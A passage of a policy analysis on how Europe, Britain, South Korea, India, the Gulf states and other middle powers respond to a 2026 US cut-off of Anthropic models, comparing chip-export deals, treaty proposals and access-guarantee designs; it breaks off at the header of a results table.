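Europe's largest plans were under way before the suspension of Anthropic's models. On 3 June the Commission published the proposed act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says the suspension nine days later gave the subject "a salience that no policy communication could have manufactured".

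Market figures support the European Commission's concern about reliance on foreign cloud providers. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies hold more than 70%. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also require member states to assess which public services need protection from foreign interference.

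Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the sums in the package are targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract. They include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large data centres for training and running AI models).

The call for companies to build the gigafactories came out on 30 July, after the order, but the Commission had announced the idea in early 2025. The call covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion in public funding and a hoped-for €20 billion in private investment (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that begins in 2028 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories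 Call*, 2026). The fear of a cut-off evidently did not make finance ministries move faster. In November the organisers moved the deadline for one part of the tender to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

The EU announced a European model a week after the order, but that project had also begun earlier. In February, the EU opened a competition for a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On 19 June it chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn, which will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The prize was up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of the EU's shared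 supercomputers for one year. That may be enough for a useful public-service model, but it is tiny compared with the resources of an American lab.

The clearest new response was the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026. The Commission promised to produce a blueprint by the end of the year for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills. The blueprint should set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws such a model. The Commission also said it would explore buying access jointly with member states. The blueprint will be guidance only, and none of these measures obliges an American company to provide access.

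The Commission wrote in the same plan that Europe must develop its own frontier AI or depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It said this would cost hundreds of billions of euros, of which public money could cover only part. The Commission hopes private investors will provide the rest. It had begun consulting member states on a European investment vehicle that would take large stakes in advanced technologies, including frontier AI, to attract private money.

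### Britain, South Korea, India and the Emirates

Other governments had also begun to respond before June 2026. In 2025 Britain announced up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies. It also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, which included data centres. Anton Leicht, who studies middle powers at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, that American negotiators brought food-safety standards into the talks in December. He said OpenAI later backed away from its part of the data-centre plans, citing energy prices and copyright rules. Bringing in food-safety standards is the linking of unrelated demands that Pauly warned against, and it happened before Britain depended on the deal for anything.

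In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete in building a national AI model. SK Telecom, which later got access to Anthropic's Mythos, led one of them. Leicht's interviewer cited a Wired report that this access had helped prompt the June order, because American officials alleged that the company had ties to China. If the report is right, a domestic company's ties to China could endanger its country's access to American models even when the government has kept every promise.

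In March 2024, India approved about 10,372 crore rupees (some $1.25 billion) for a five-year programme that subsidises computing power and Indian models. The United Arab Emirates has released its own open-weight models and agreed with the United States in 2025 to build a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but it needed American permission to import the chips. Leicht thinks this permission was so hard to get that the Emirates could not also demand guaranteed access to models.

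Stanford and Carnegie found that such ambitions far exceed what countries can carry out, because many projects lack clear funding or technical expertise. The Indian, British and Korean programmes may all produce useful models, but their budgets seem too small to produce replacements for the best American ones.

### Buying from several suppliers

In *Import Imperatives*, written before the cut-off, Leicht (2026) advised middle powers to import frontier AI and spread the risk over several contracts. He warned that a supplier might raise its prices or offer a worse version of its model, which importers could guard against by avoiding lock-in. A supplier might also ration access because it needs its processors for training or for customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI, so an importer would need suppliers that run their models in different countries, and perhaps some data centres of its own.

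The third danger is a complete cut-off. Leicht thought protecting a whole economy against one would be ruinously expensive. He suggested that states use secure domestic systems for national security, and that Europe share a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. He expected a cut-off to be rare, because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Four months later, Washington ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models.

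Leicht has since proposed a more specific deal called compute-for-access. A country would let an AI company build a large data centre quickly, for instance a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the company would promise to sell in that country any model it sells in the United States. If Washington then tried to exclude foreigners, the company would risk losing computing power it needed, so it would lobby against the exclusion. The data centre would be a hostage in Williamson's sense, although the host country might later be tempted to demand more from the company because the building cannot be moved.

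The promise of equal access would not have helped in June because, as Leicht himself points out, Americans lost Fable 5 too. The deal protects against commercial discrimination and is weakest when officials believe that security is at stake. In *When access to frontier AI becomes a geopolitical switch*, Lundblad and Ballesteros see the same limit to a customer's bargaining power and recommend contracts with guaranteed continuity, fallback access to essential assets and real penalties for withdrawal. A company under a government order could probably argue that it had no choice, so a penalty might have to fall on the government to have much effect.

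Data-centre deals also have a drawback for the provider, because a company with a data centre in a partner state would lobby against every cut-off, including one that punished the partner for ignoring smugglers. Such a deal would lower both q, the risk of an arbitrary cut-off, and p, the chance that shirking leads to one. Some lobbying would do little harm, since a reliable provider needs to punish only a few of the offenders it detects, but a company able to block every cut-off would remove the partner's incentive to enforce.

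### A joint frontier model

Days after the June order, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what a group of middle powers would need to build a frontier model themselves. He started from the premise that if the frontier matters greatly and the United States is unreliable, only owning a frontier model gives real security. He estimated the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and warned that the details could be far off.

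| Item | Estimated cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit public opposition | 80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American labs | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Government supercomputers and rented processors for the first months | 25 |
| Power supply and grid improvements | 13 |
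| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |

Under Leicht's proposal, the EU, Canada and Australia would start the group, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. He doubts that those last three would reliably join at first, because they need American protection. Washington would also have strong reason to lure members away one at a time, for example by offering one data centres and an exemption from export controls. He would therefore have members commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably.

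Nearly every early step depends on the United States, the country the project is meant to escape. The chips would come from Nvidia, the best coding agents would come from American labs, and many of the engineers would be former employees of those labs. To maintain its supply of chips, the coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips from American industry.

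*The Moonshot* is more pessimistic about resources than an earlier Oxford proposal, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which argued that Europe and similar countries could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned computing capacity. Pooling seven gigafactories of the size the Commission originally described, about 100,000 chips each, would provide about 700,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks necessary, and the gigafactories would also have to serve researchers and small companies. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, add that Europe lacks the cheap power and the salaries that such work needs. Leicht concludes that no cabinet will agree to spend this much on such a speculative bet.

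A successful project would also complicate AI restraint, because a state that polices large training runs on the provider's behalf would be starting one of the largest in the world. If the June order pushed governments toward such projects, it made another frontier developer more likely.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of backing a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington restricts the best models and they prove decisive, a second-best model will not help, and its makers can no longer learn from the models they are following. If access stays open, he argues, importing is cheaper. He may be right about national strategy, but in the earlier example a fallback worth about three-quarters as much as access is enough to end the provider's leverage.

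### Pooling leverage over the supply chain

*The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by the blogger guywj, proposes a cheaper first step than building a joint model. The same middle powers would threaten to withhold what American AI companies need from them, and ask for frontier access in return. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory, Japan makes chip equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. If the coalition held together, it would save $500 billion. If it fell apart, its members would learn at little expense that a joint model would have failed too.

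The reply acknowledges the main evidence against it. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet the Netherlands gained almost nothing from this in talks over export controls. The United States could pressure the Dutch through security, finance and trade, and having ASML only attracted more of that pressure. A coalition would be harder to pressure, but nobody has tested one. Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the other side will then find new suppliers. A coalition that uses its lithography machines to bargain for access also cannot easily use them again to protect a joint model.

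A provider that wants enforcement has less to fear from this strategy than from a partner having its own model. If the partner can retaliate, the provider has more to lose from an arbitrary cut-off. This lowers q and strengthens the partner's incentive to enforce, while the partner's outside option, o, stays the same. But, as with compute-for-access, the partner could also retaliate against a justified cut-off.

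### Open-weight models, many of them Chinese

Downloading an open-weight model is the fastest way to prepare for a cut-off. It requires no treaty and little money beyond the hardware, and the best open-weight models are months behind the frontier. In 2026 most of the leading ones were Chinese. Leicht asks whether China would keep releasing them once other countries relied on them. China might stop, but governments would keep the models they had already downloaded and lose only later versions. Hidden flaws are a more immediate worry for sensitive work.

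Partners that rely on Chinese models as a fallback face a conflict when they enforce American chip controls. Stopping chip smuggling, or refusing to rent processors to Chinese companies, slows the developers of those models. A partner that enforces the controls well would gradually weaken its fallback and become more dependent on the United States. A partner that foresees this has another reason to enforce less.

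Countries outside the United States and China could take a middle course by agreeing on common standards and jointly buying open models and varied hardware. Stanford and Carnegie call this a "third stack". They expect that countries would struggle to organise it and that Washington would respond with separate offers to individual members.

### The American case against digital sovereignty

American officials argue that these efforts harm the countries making them. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had told its diplomats to oppose foreign data-sovereignty laws, on the grounds that such laws raise costs and security risks and limit AI and cloud services. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered an alternative, in which allies would import the full range of American AI technology, from chips to applications.

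A government that forces its ministries and companies to use a weaker domestic product makes them less productive. Leicht, who favours American imports, jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log in to the official video software, then give up and use the phone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* likewise advises middle powers against trying to match the United States and China in everything, and recommends physical and industrial AI because they are already strong in manufacturing and robotics.

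But when the State Department made its argument about the cost of independence, four months before the June order, it assumed that supply would be reliable. A partner could agree about the cost and still want insurance against being cut off. Washington could reduce that demand by guaranteeing future access, which the EU has so far failed to get it to do.

### How soon the alternatives could matter

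Partners can already fall back on open-weight models for routine work, and according to Stanford FSI, "good enough" AI may meet many countries' goals. If a partner in the earlier example got three-quarters of the value of access from routine work, and an open model did that work equally well, its outside option would be 7.5. Even if it had no substitute for the provider's model in other work, its expected loss from shirking would be 2.25, barely more than the 2 it saves.

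Running these models for a whole economy takes more hardware than most partners have. Leicht considers 18 to 24 months a realistic time to build a big data centre. The EU planned to choose its gigafactories in early 2027 and have them working within 18 months, by the second half of 2028, but the later deadline may delay some of them. The EU would reach its goal of tripling data-centre capacity in 2031 at the earliest.

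Partners will probably remain dependent longest in cyber defence, where a lag of a few months matters most. The contingency measures in the European Commission's action plan might reduce the confusion after a cut-off, but they cannot supply a missing model. Leicht thinks a joint project might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project starts. A coalition that began in 2027 would therefore have no comparable model before 2029, and there is no sign of one beginning. The gap could also grow in the meantime. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview, reports that he expects this because American labs are showing less of their best work.

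A partner's plan to build its own model can weaken its enforcement before the model exists. If everyone knew that the partner's model would match the provider's from 2030, the partner would lose nothing by being cut off from that year on. It would therefore have no reason to enforce in 2029, which would leave it no reason to enforce in 2028, and so on back to the present. Real projects have no such certain date. If a partner's project has a 25% chance of succeeding each year, and so takes four years on average, the expected loss from shirking in the original example falls from 18 to about 4.2. The partner would still enforce, but the provider would have much less room to miss violations or break its own promises.

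## Agreements that tie AI access to enforcement

A partner state that cannot build its own frontier model can try to obtain foreign AI through an agreement. The agreement has to settle what the partner receives, what it must do in return, who decides whether it has complied, and what the provider can take back if it hasn't. The United States has come closest to writing such terms, though it has mostly offered chips rather than models.

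### The AI Diffusion Rule

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation that the Biden administration published in January 2025, foreign governments could get more chips by cooperating with Washington. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. The US would normally refuse to allow sales to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country was in a middle group with a limit on its purchases. Only ten of the EU's 27 members, including Sweden and Spain, were among the close partners, and the rest, such as Poland and Greece, were in the middle group.

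Each middle-tier country's chip limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip power), or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A government could double its limit by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list of countries that had signed was still empty in the published text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

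A government's signature benefited its companies much more. A company from a middle country could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance, only if its government had an arrangement with Washington. Once approved, it could install the equivalent of up to about 40,000 H100s in any one country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's own limit.

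In return, the companies took on most of the detailed duties. They had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, vet their staff, list their customers and explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to measure how long signals took to reach nearby servers. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

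The rule was strictest about model weights. Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the user's headquarters were outside the favoured countries. Companies from favoured countries could still store weights in a middle country if they ran the facility and met the security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have narrowed as open-weight models improved.

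Validated companies could offer API access to their models from these data centres. BIS would restrict such access only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. In line with the argument for revocable access, the rule kept weights away from most partners. But it required governments to cooperate only if they wanted more chips, not in return for API access, the benefit that is easiest to withdraw.

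BIS alone judged whether a company had met its conditions, and it reviewed the country limits with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It could revoke a company's approved status or refuse it further licences. If the United States or the partner government ended their arrangement, BIS could also revoke the status of the partner's companies and stop other approved companies from operating in that country. The rule did not require the United States to prove a breach before ending an arrangement, whereas the Tarapur agreement had at least given India a reasonable time to correct one.

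None of these penalties would have removed chips already in place. The limit covered all the chips a country had received since 2025, so a partner that filled its doubled limit and then stopped enforcing could have kept the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. It would have lost only the chance of a higher limit in later years.

The rule lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". A government that had begun rewriting its export laws to earn the larger limit would have lost the reward through no fault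 of its own. In the repeated game, the chance that a new administration will drop its predecessor's promises adds to q, the yearly risk of an arbitrary cut-off.

### Chips for the Gulf

Washington then turned to separate deals. On 15 May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership that included plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring their national-security regulations closer to American ones and to put strong protections in place against the diversion of American technology. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Reuters reported that under the preliminary terms, the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies with data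 centres there.

Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. The two companies also signed security assurances that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Replacing hardware is a good condition to set before delivery, because an inspector can check whether the old equipment is gone. Preventing diversion, however, takes continuous work after the chips arrive.

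In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting conditions, and BIS would monitor their compliance. If either company broke the conditions, the United States could refuse further shipments, but it would have more control over chips that American companies run in the Gulf.

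Access to these chips depended on investment as well as enforcement. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had issued the first licences under the Emirati deal after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest in the United States. If a later shipment were delayed, the Emirates might not know whether Washington was unhappy with their customs work or with their investments. Pauly's advice to attach a separate penalty to each demand would apply here.

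The deals also have a narrower aim than AI restraint. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advised continuing to work with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that would keep them from overtaking the United States in AI computing power. The terms the United States announced concern diversion and investment. A Gulf state could meet all of them and still let an approved company train a dangerous model on its territory.

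### Malaysia's controls

Malaysia tightened its controls without a promise of chips in return. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, on 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a permit requirement for American AI chips. Companies also had to give the authorities 30 days' notice before shipping an item not on the official control list if they knew or suspected it would be misused. The timing suggests that the threat of restrictions influenced Malaysia, though the United States had also been pressing its government for months.

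That October the two countries signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. It was one of several that President Trump concluded during the visit, with terms meant to secure critical minerals for AI hardware, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Malaysia also agreed to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology and to keep its companies from undermining American export controls. In return, it received better tariff terms, which the United States can withdraw, but no guaranteed supply of chips or models.

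In November 2026, 16 months after Malaysia introduced its permits, BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips bound for the country. Malaysia could complain that it was penalised despite doing what Washington wanted, while Washington could answer that restricted chips kept passing through Malaysia after the permits began. Both complaints may be fair, because neither government had specified how many inspections, prosecutions or traced shipments would be enough. A written standard would have given Malaysia a clearer target and some assurance that meeting it would protect its chip supply.

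### The American AI Exports Program

While BIS restricts exports to risky destinations, the Commerce Department also runs the American AI Exports Program to increase exports to allies. The programme began with an executive order in July 2025, and the department launched it that October. It offers allies the "full American AI stack", which MeriTalk reports includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of American companies propose packages, and the government helps to sell those it selects. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reported that the department was still compiling a list of priority packages to promote abroad.

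The order requires the packages to comply with American export controls but does not require the buyer's government to enforce anything, so a partner could receive AI through the programme without taking on new duties. The programme is meant to get other countries to adopt American technology before they adopt China's, which would give Washington a commercial reason not to cut a partner off.

What the United States could withdraw would depend on the export package. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the American think tank IFP, recommends letting cloud services operated by American companies count as exports. The operator could then end a foreign customer's access as easily as a domestic customer's. For governments worried about sovereignty, IFP recommends hardware inside the country and confidential computing to protect the model's weights. It also suggests giving buyers the means to evaluate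 models themselves, which might persuade a government that an American model works well and safely but would not guarantee continued access.

### Pax Silica and the talks on trusted partners

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that it also sought to coordinate export controls against China. France had likened the initiative to colonisation, and some member states wanted to know how it would work and what say they would have. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission gave them assurances on its governance before they approved membership in early June 2026. The Commission signed on 25 June, according to SupplyChainBrain's *EU Joins 'Pax Silica' AI Supply Chain Initiative*. This was less than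 two weeks after the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

In Reiners's account for CEPA, France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but the United States did not promise it. The United States wanted European help against China's hold on critical minerals and got the EU's signature, but no promise to enforce chip controls.

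The result shows how hard it is to trade enforcement for assurance, even between allies. The EU would have had to give up some control over ASML's exports, its strongest bargaining asset, in return for a promise from a government that had just switched off two models without warning. The United States would have had to limit its freedom to impose export controls in an emergency. The June order had made an American promise more valuable to Europeans but also harder to believe, so the result might have been different in a calmer year.

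Even the guarantees that France obtained are weak, because they are informal and a later American administration could ignore them. European support for the initiative may not be deep, since *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that governments authorised membership without a debate in the European Parliament or a published assessment of its effects. Membership has not protected other countries from American controls. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and 11 months later BIS put it on the same licensing list as Malaysia.

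G7 leaders discussed a more direct exchange in mid-June 2026, days after the order against Anthropic. According to Reuters, the talks concerned giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Model access would have been the reward, as advocates of revocable access recommend. Writing in October, Reiners reported no agreement from the talks.

The effect of such a scheme would depend largely on how it defined trust. If the United States trusted countries because they were old allies, as it did with the favoured group in the Diffusion Rule, they would have little reason to enforce more strictly than before. If trust depended on a country's record of catching smugglers and inspecting data centres, partners could gain or lose access depending on how well they enforced. They might still refuse to take part if the United States alone kept the record.

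### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement designed to restrain dangerous AI, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and control exports of chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting the agreement. The shared benefits would compensate members for what they give up under the other two commitments.

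O'Keefe lists several benefits that members might choose from. Subsidised access to frontier models, processors reserved for a member's use and cash paid in instalments would be easy to withdraw. But a member that had received help adapting models to local needs or training its own experts would keep what it had gained. He wants recipient countries to have a large say in choosing the benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

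O'Keefe also warns that a member might leave the agreement with the chips and model weights it had received. Benefits must therefore make the recipient more capable without letting it keep everything if it defects. He does not claim to have solved this problem, but he calls for technical and political tools to address it and says the whole plan may depend on them.

To check compliance, an international organisation would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful states such as the United States would use their intelligence and police services. The group could expel a member that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software. Members might hesitate to impose such a drastic penalty for a failing like a poorly run customs office. O'Keefe thinks members may also want procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". These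 could reassure smaller members that one government will not cut them off on its own.

A later proposal relies more heavily on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would be a more neutral judge than BIS. Certification would also give the country a stated standard to meet, which Malaysia lacked. But a country that lost its certification would still have the chips it had already imported.

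### A draft agreement to halt dangerous development

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, has written a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which some 2025 models had already exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

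Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. They would have to update their list of chips at least every 90 days, announce each transfer two weeks ahead, restrict some AI research and protect whistleblowers. If the coalition suspected a hidden site in a member country, that country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. These duties go far beyond the permits and customs searches that the United States has asked of Malaysia.

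In return, members could keep using existing AI and trade chips with one another. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment, after considering whether the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. The draft treats this equipment as riskier to share than chips because a country with its own fab no longer depends on chip shipments.

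A member's chips would stay on its soil and could remain in private hands, but they would be easier to take out of use than ordinary exported chips. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to them. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in a few known places would also make it easier for other members to disable them if a country kept breaking the rules. Disabling chips is a far graver step than closing an API account, and governments would be slower to take it. The coalition could also limit chip production to little more than the world needs to replace worn-out chips. A member barred from buying replacements would then lose computing power over several years.

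Rewards matter less in this draft than in O'Keefe's plan. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, with access to AI infrastructure as an added incentive and sanctions for those that still refuse. If they are right, members would enforce the agreement largely for their own safety. But experts at the Stanford and Carnegie workshop in June 2026 reported that many middle powers still saw catastrophic AI risks as remote.

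The coalition would have a technical body to judge compliance, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Both would also have to approve any inspection of a suspected hidden site, so either could protect itself or a friendly country. A smaller country that lost its chip supply would have no vote on the decision, at least while the two powers were the council's only members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected, and a majority could order an inspection. That council would give partners more assurance, though the two leading powers might be less willing to accept it.

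### Chips, access and penalties compared

| Arrangement | Benefit | Duty of the partner state | Who judges | What can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (dropped in 2025) | More chips | Align export controls and security with the US | United States | Future chips and approved status |
| Gulf deals | Chips, many of them for American operators | Prevent diversion; invest in the US | United States | Future chips, and services that American companies run |
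| Malaysia's trade agreement | Better tariff terms | Cooperate on technology controls | Each government for itself | Tariff terms |
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, models and software | None specific to enforcement | Not applicable | Depends on the package |
| Pax Silica (EU) | Supply-chain cooperation | No duty to copy US chip controls | Not applicable | Little of value |
| Chips for Peace (proposal) | Model access, computing power, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI; control exports | International body and other members | Access and future chips, through expulsion |
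| Secure Chips Agreement (proposal) | Chips | Regulate frontier AI | International agency | Future chips |
| MIRI draft (proposal) | Existing AI and chips | Halt large training runs; accept inspectors | Technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes | Future chips, and perhaps the use of installed ones |

Six of these eight arrangements offer chips or the computing power they provide. Only the exports programme and Chips for Peace plainly offer continuing access to a provider's models, and the exports programme does not require enforcement in return. The argument for revocable access is about rewarding another state's enforcement with access to models. Governments have discussed this kind of bargain, at the G7 and perhaps elsewhere, but none has yet put one into force.

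The preference for chips comes partly from export-control law, which was written for goods that cross borders. Partners also ask for chips because hardware at home gives them more independence. Many of them trust API access less than any other form of AI, so a provider that insisted on it alone might have to offer better models, a lower price or firmer guarantees to get the same enforcement.

The leverage from future chip shipments is greatest while a country is building its data centres, as the Gulf states are now. It weakens once the country has as many chips as it can power.

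No provider appears to have penalized a government under any of these arrangements for enforcing too little. The Diffusion Rule never took effect, the Gulf deals are recent, and the three proposals have not been implemented. It is therefore too early to say whether written penalties would work better than the unwritten threats that Malaysia and Singapore have faced.

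## Arrangements between full control and full transfer

A provider that controls access can cut off even a partner that has kept every promise, but once the partner holds the weights, it loses little by failing to enforce AI restraint. An arrangement between these extremes has to deter the partner from shirking by threatening its access, and assure it that complying will protect that access. Seven designs try to do both, though few have been proposed for AI in this form and several are only analogies with other fields.

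### Older weights now, newer models by API

The provider could hand over the weights of a model a generation or two old and sell access to its newest models through an API. If it later cut off API access, the partner's hospitals and tax offices could fall back on the older model. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) similarly recommends closed frontier models for trusted foreign markets and open-weight models for countries that insist on local control, but it does not tie either to enforcement.

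In the repeated game, holding older weights protects the partner against arbitrary cut-offs but weakens the provider's leverage. Suppose the partner faces a 20% yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off, and the older weights would raise the value of its outside option from 4 to 6 a year. The partner would sign only if the disruption from a cut-off were worth no more than about 22 without the weights, or about 42 with them. But the weights would also cut its expected loss from shirking from 5.1 to 2.6, only slightly more than the 2 it saves by shirking.

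This design is most likely to fail by giving the partner too much. If the provider released each model's weights after a year and frontier progress halted, the partner would soon have the weights of the best model. The provider would therefore have to stop these transfers during a halt.

### Sealed machines with expiring licences

A sealed model hosted in the partner's country runs only until its licence expires, so a partner that fails to enforce restraint loses the model unless the supplier renews the licence. CNAS recommends the underlying technology, confidential computing, for a different purpose, which is that it can hide a government's data from the cloud company. In April 2026, at least two American companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud service, and CNAS suggests the American AI Exports Program help pay the difference.

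If only the provider can renew the licence, a 90-day term assures the partner of at most 90 days' access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals in which the parties to a treaty hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This works for halting development, but a partner's hospitals would then depend on several governments at once. To give the partner more assurance, renewal could require signatures from any two of the provider, the partner and a neutral body. The neutral body could then side with the partner to keep the model running against the provider's wishes, or with the provider to stop it.

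The most likely failure is that the partner government breaks the seal on machines in its own building. Local hardware is also vulnerable to outside attack. CNAS notes that Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three regional data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where data-residency rules limited the use of backups abroad.

### Notice periods and stepped reductions

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that allies need to know what protects them against abrupt withdrawal of access. It expects close allies to bargain for better models and shorter delays, while other partners get tighter monitoring and less notice. An agreement could set both the notice period and the stages for reducing access. The provider might first withhold new releases, then slow the service, then halve the partner's use, and close the accounts only after six months'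 warning.

Giving notice before revoking access reduces the provider's leverage only a little. With a fully reliable provider, the partner's expected loss from shirking falls only from 18 to 16.6 with six months' notice and to 15.3 with a year's notice, even if the partner stops enforcing on the day the warning arrives. The partner gains time to move its public services to another model, though it may also use that time to collect outputs and train a model on them.

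The emergency exception is the weak point. No government would promise six months' notice to a user who was attacking power stations, so the exception is necessary, but a provider could avoid the notice period by calling an ordinary dispute an emergency.

### A panel that rules before withdrawal

Before the provider withdraws anything important, a neutral panel could decide whether the partner has broken the agreement. Earlier proposals for AI treaties include international bodies that certify or expel members, but the idea of a tribunal for disputes over model access still rests mainly on an analogy with trade law.

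Such a panel could demand strong proof without ruining deterrence. A fully reliable provider has to punish only about one in nine detected offenders to keep the partner in the example enforcing, so the panel could acquit many guilty partners. It could acquit fewer if the provider often ignored its rulings.

A powerful member can also disable a panel by blocking appointments to it. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new appeals. An AI panel would be harder to disable if its members stayed in office until their replacements took office.

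### Weights in escrow

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have an agent hold the source code and release it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI provider could similarly deposit its model weights with a neutral agent, who would release them to a partner if the panel found that the provider had cut off the partner's access even though the partner had complied.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a related use of escrow, in which the United States would deposit resources and lose them if it broke a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten an adversary's survival. They call this a reducible cost, which a state bears at the start and recovers by keeping its word. The deposit gives the state a material reason to keep its promise even if its voters wouldn't mind it being broken. Patell and Guest consider the proposal speculative and largely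 without precedent.

The table shows results from the repeated game for several designs, with the same invented numbers and a 20% yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off. The first column of figures measures deterrence, and the partner enforces when that figure is above 2. The second shows how much better off a compliant partner expects to be than if it had never signed.

| Design | Expected loss from shirking | Gain from signing and complying |
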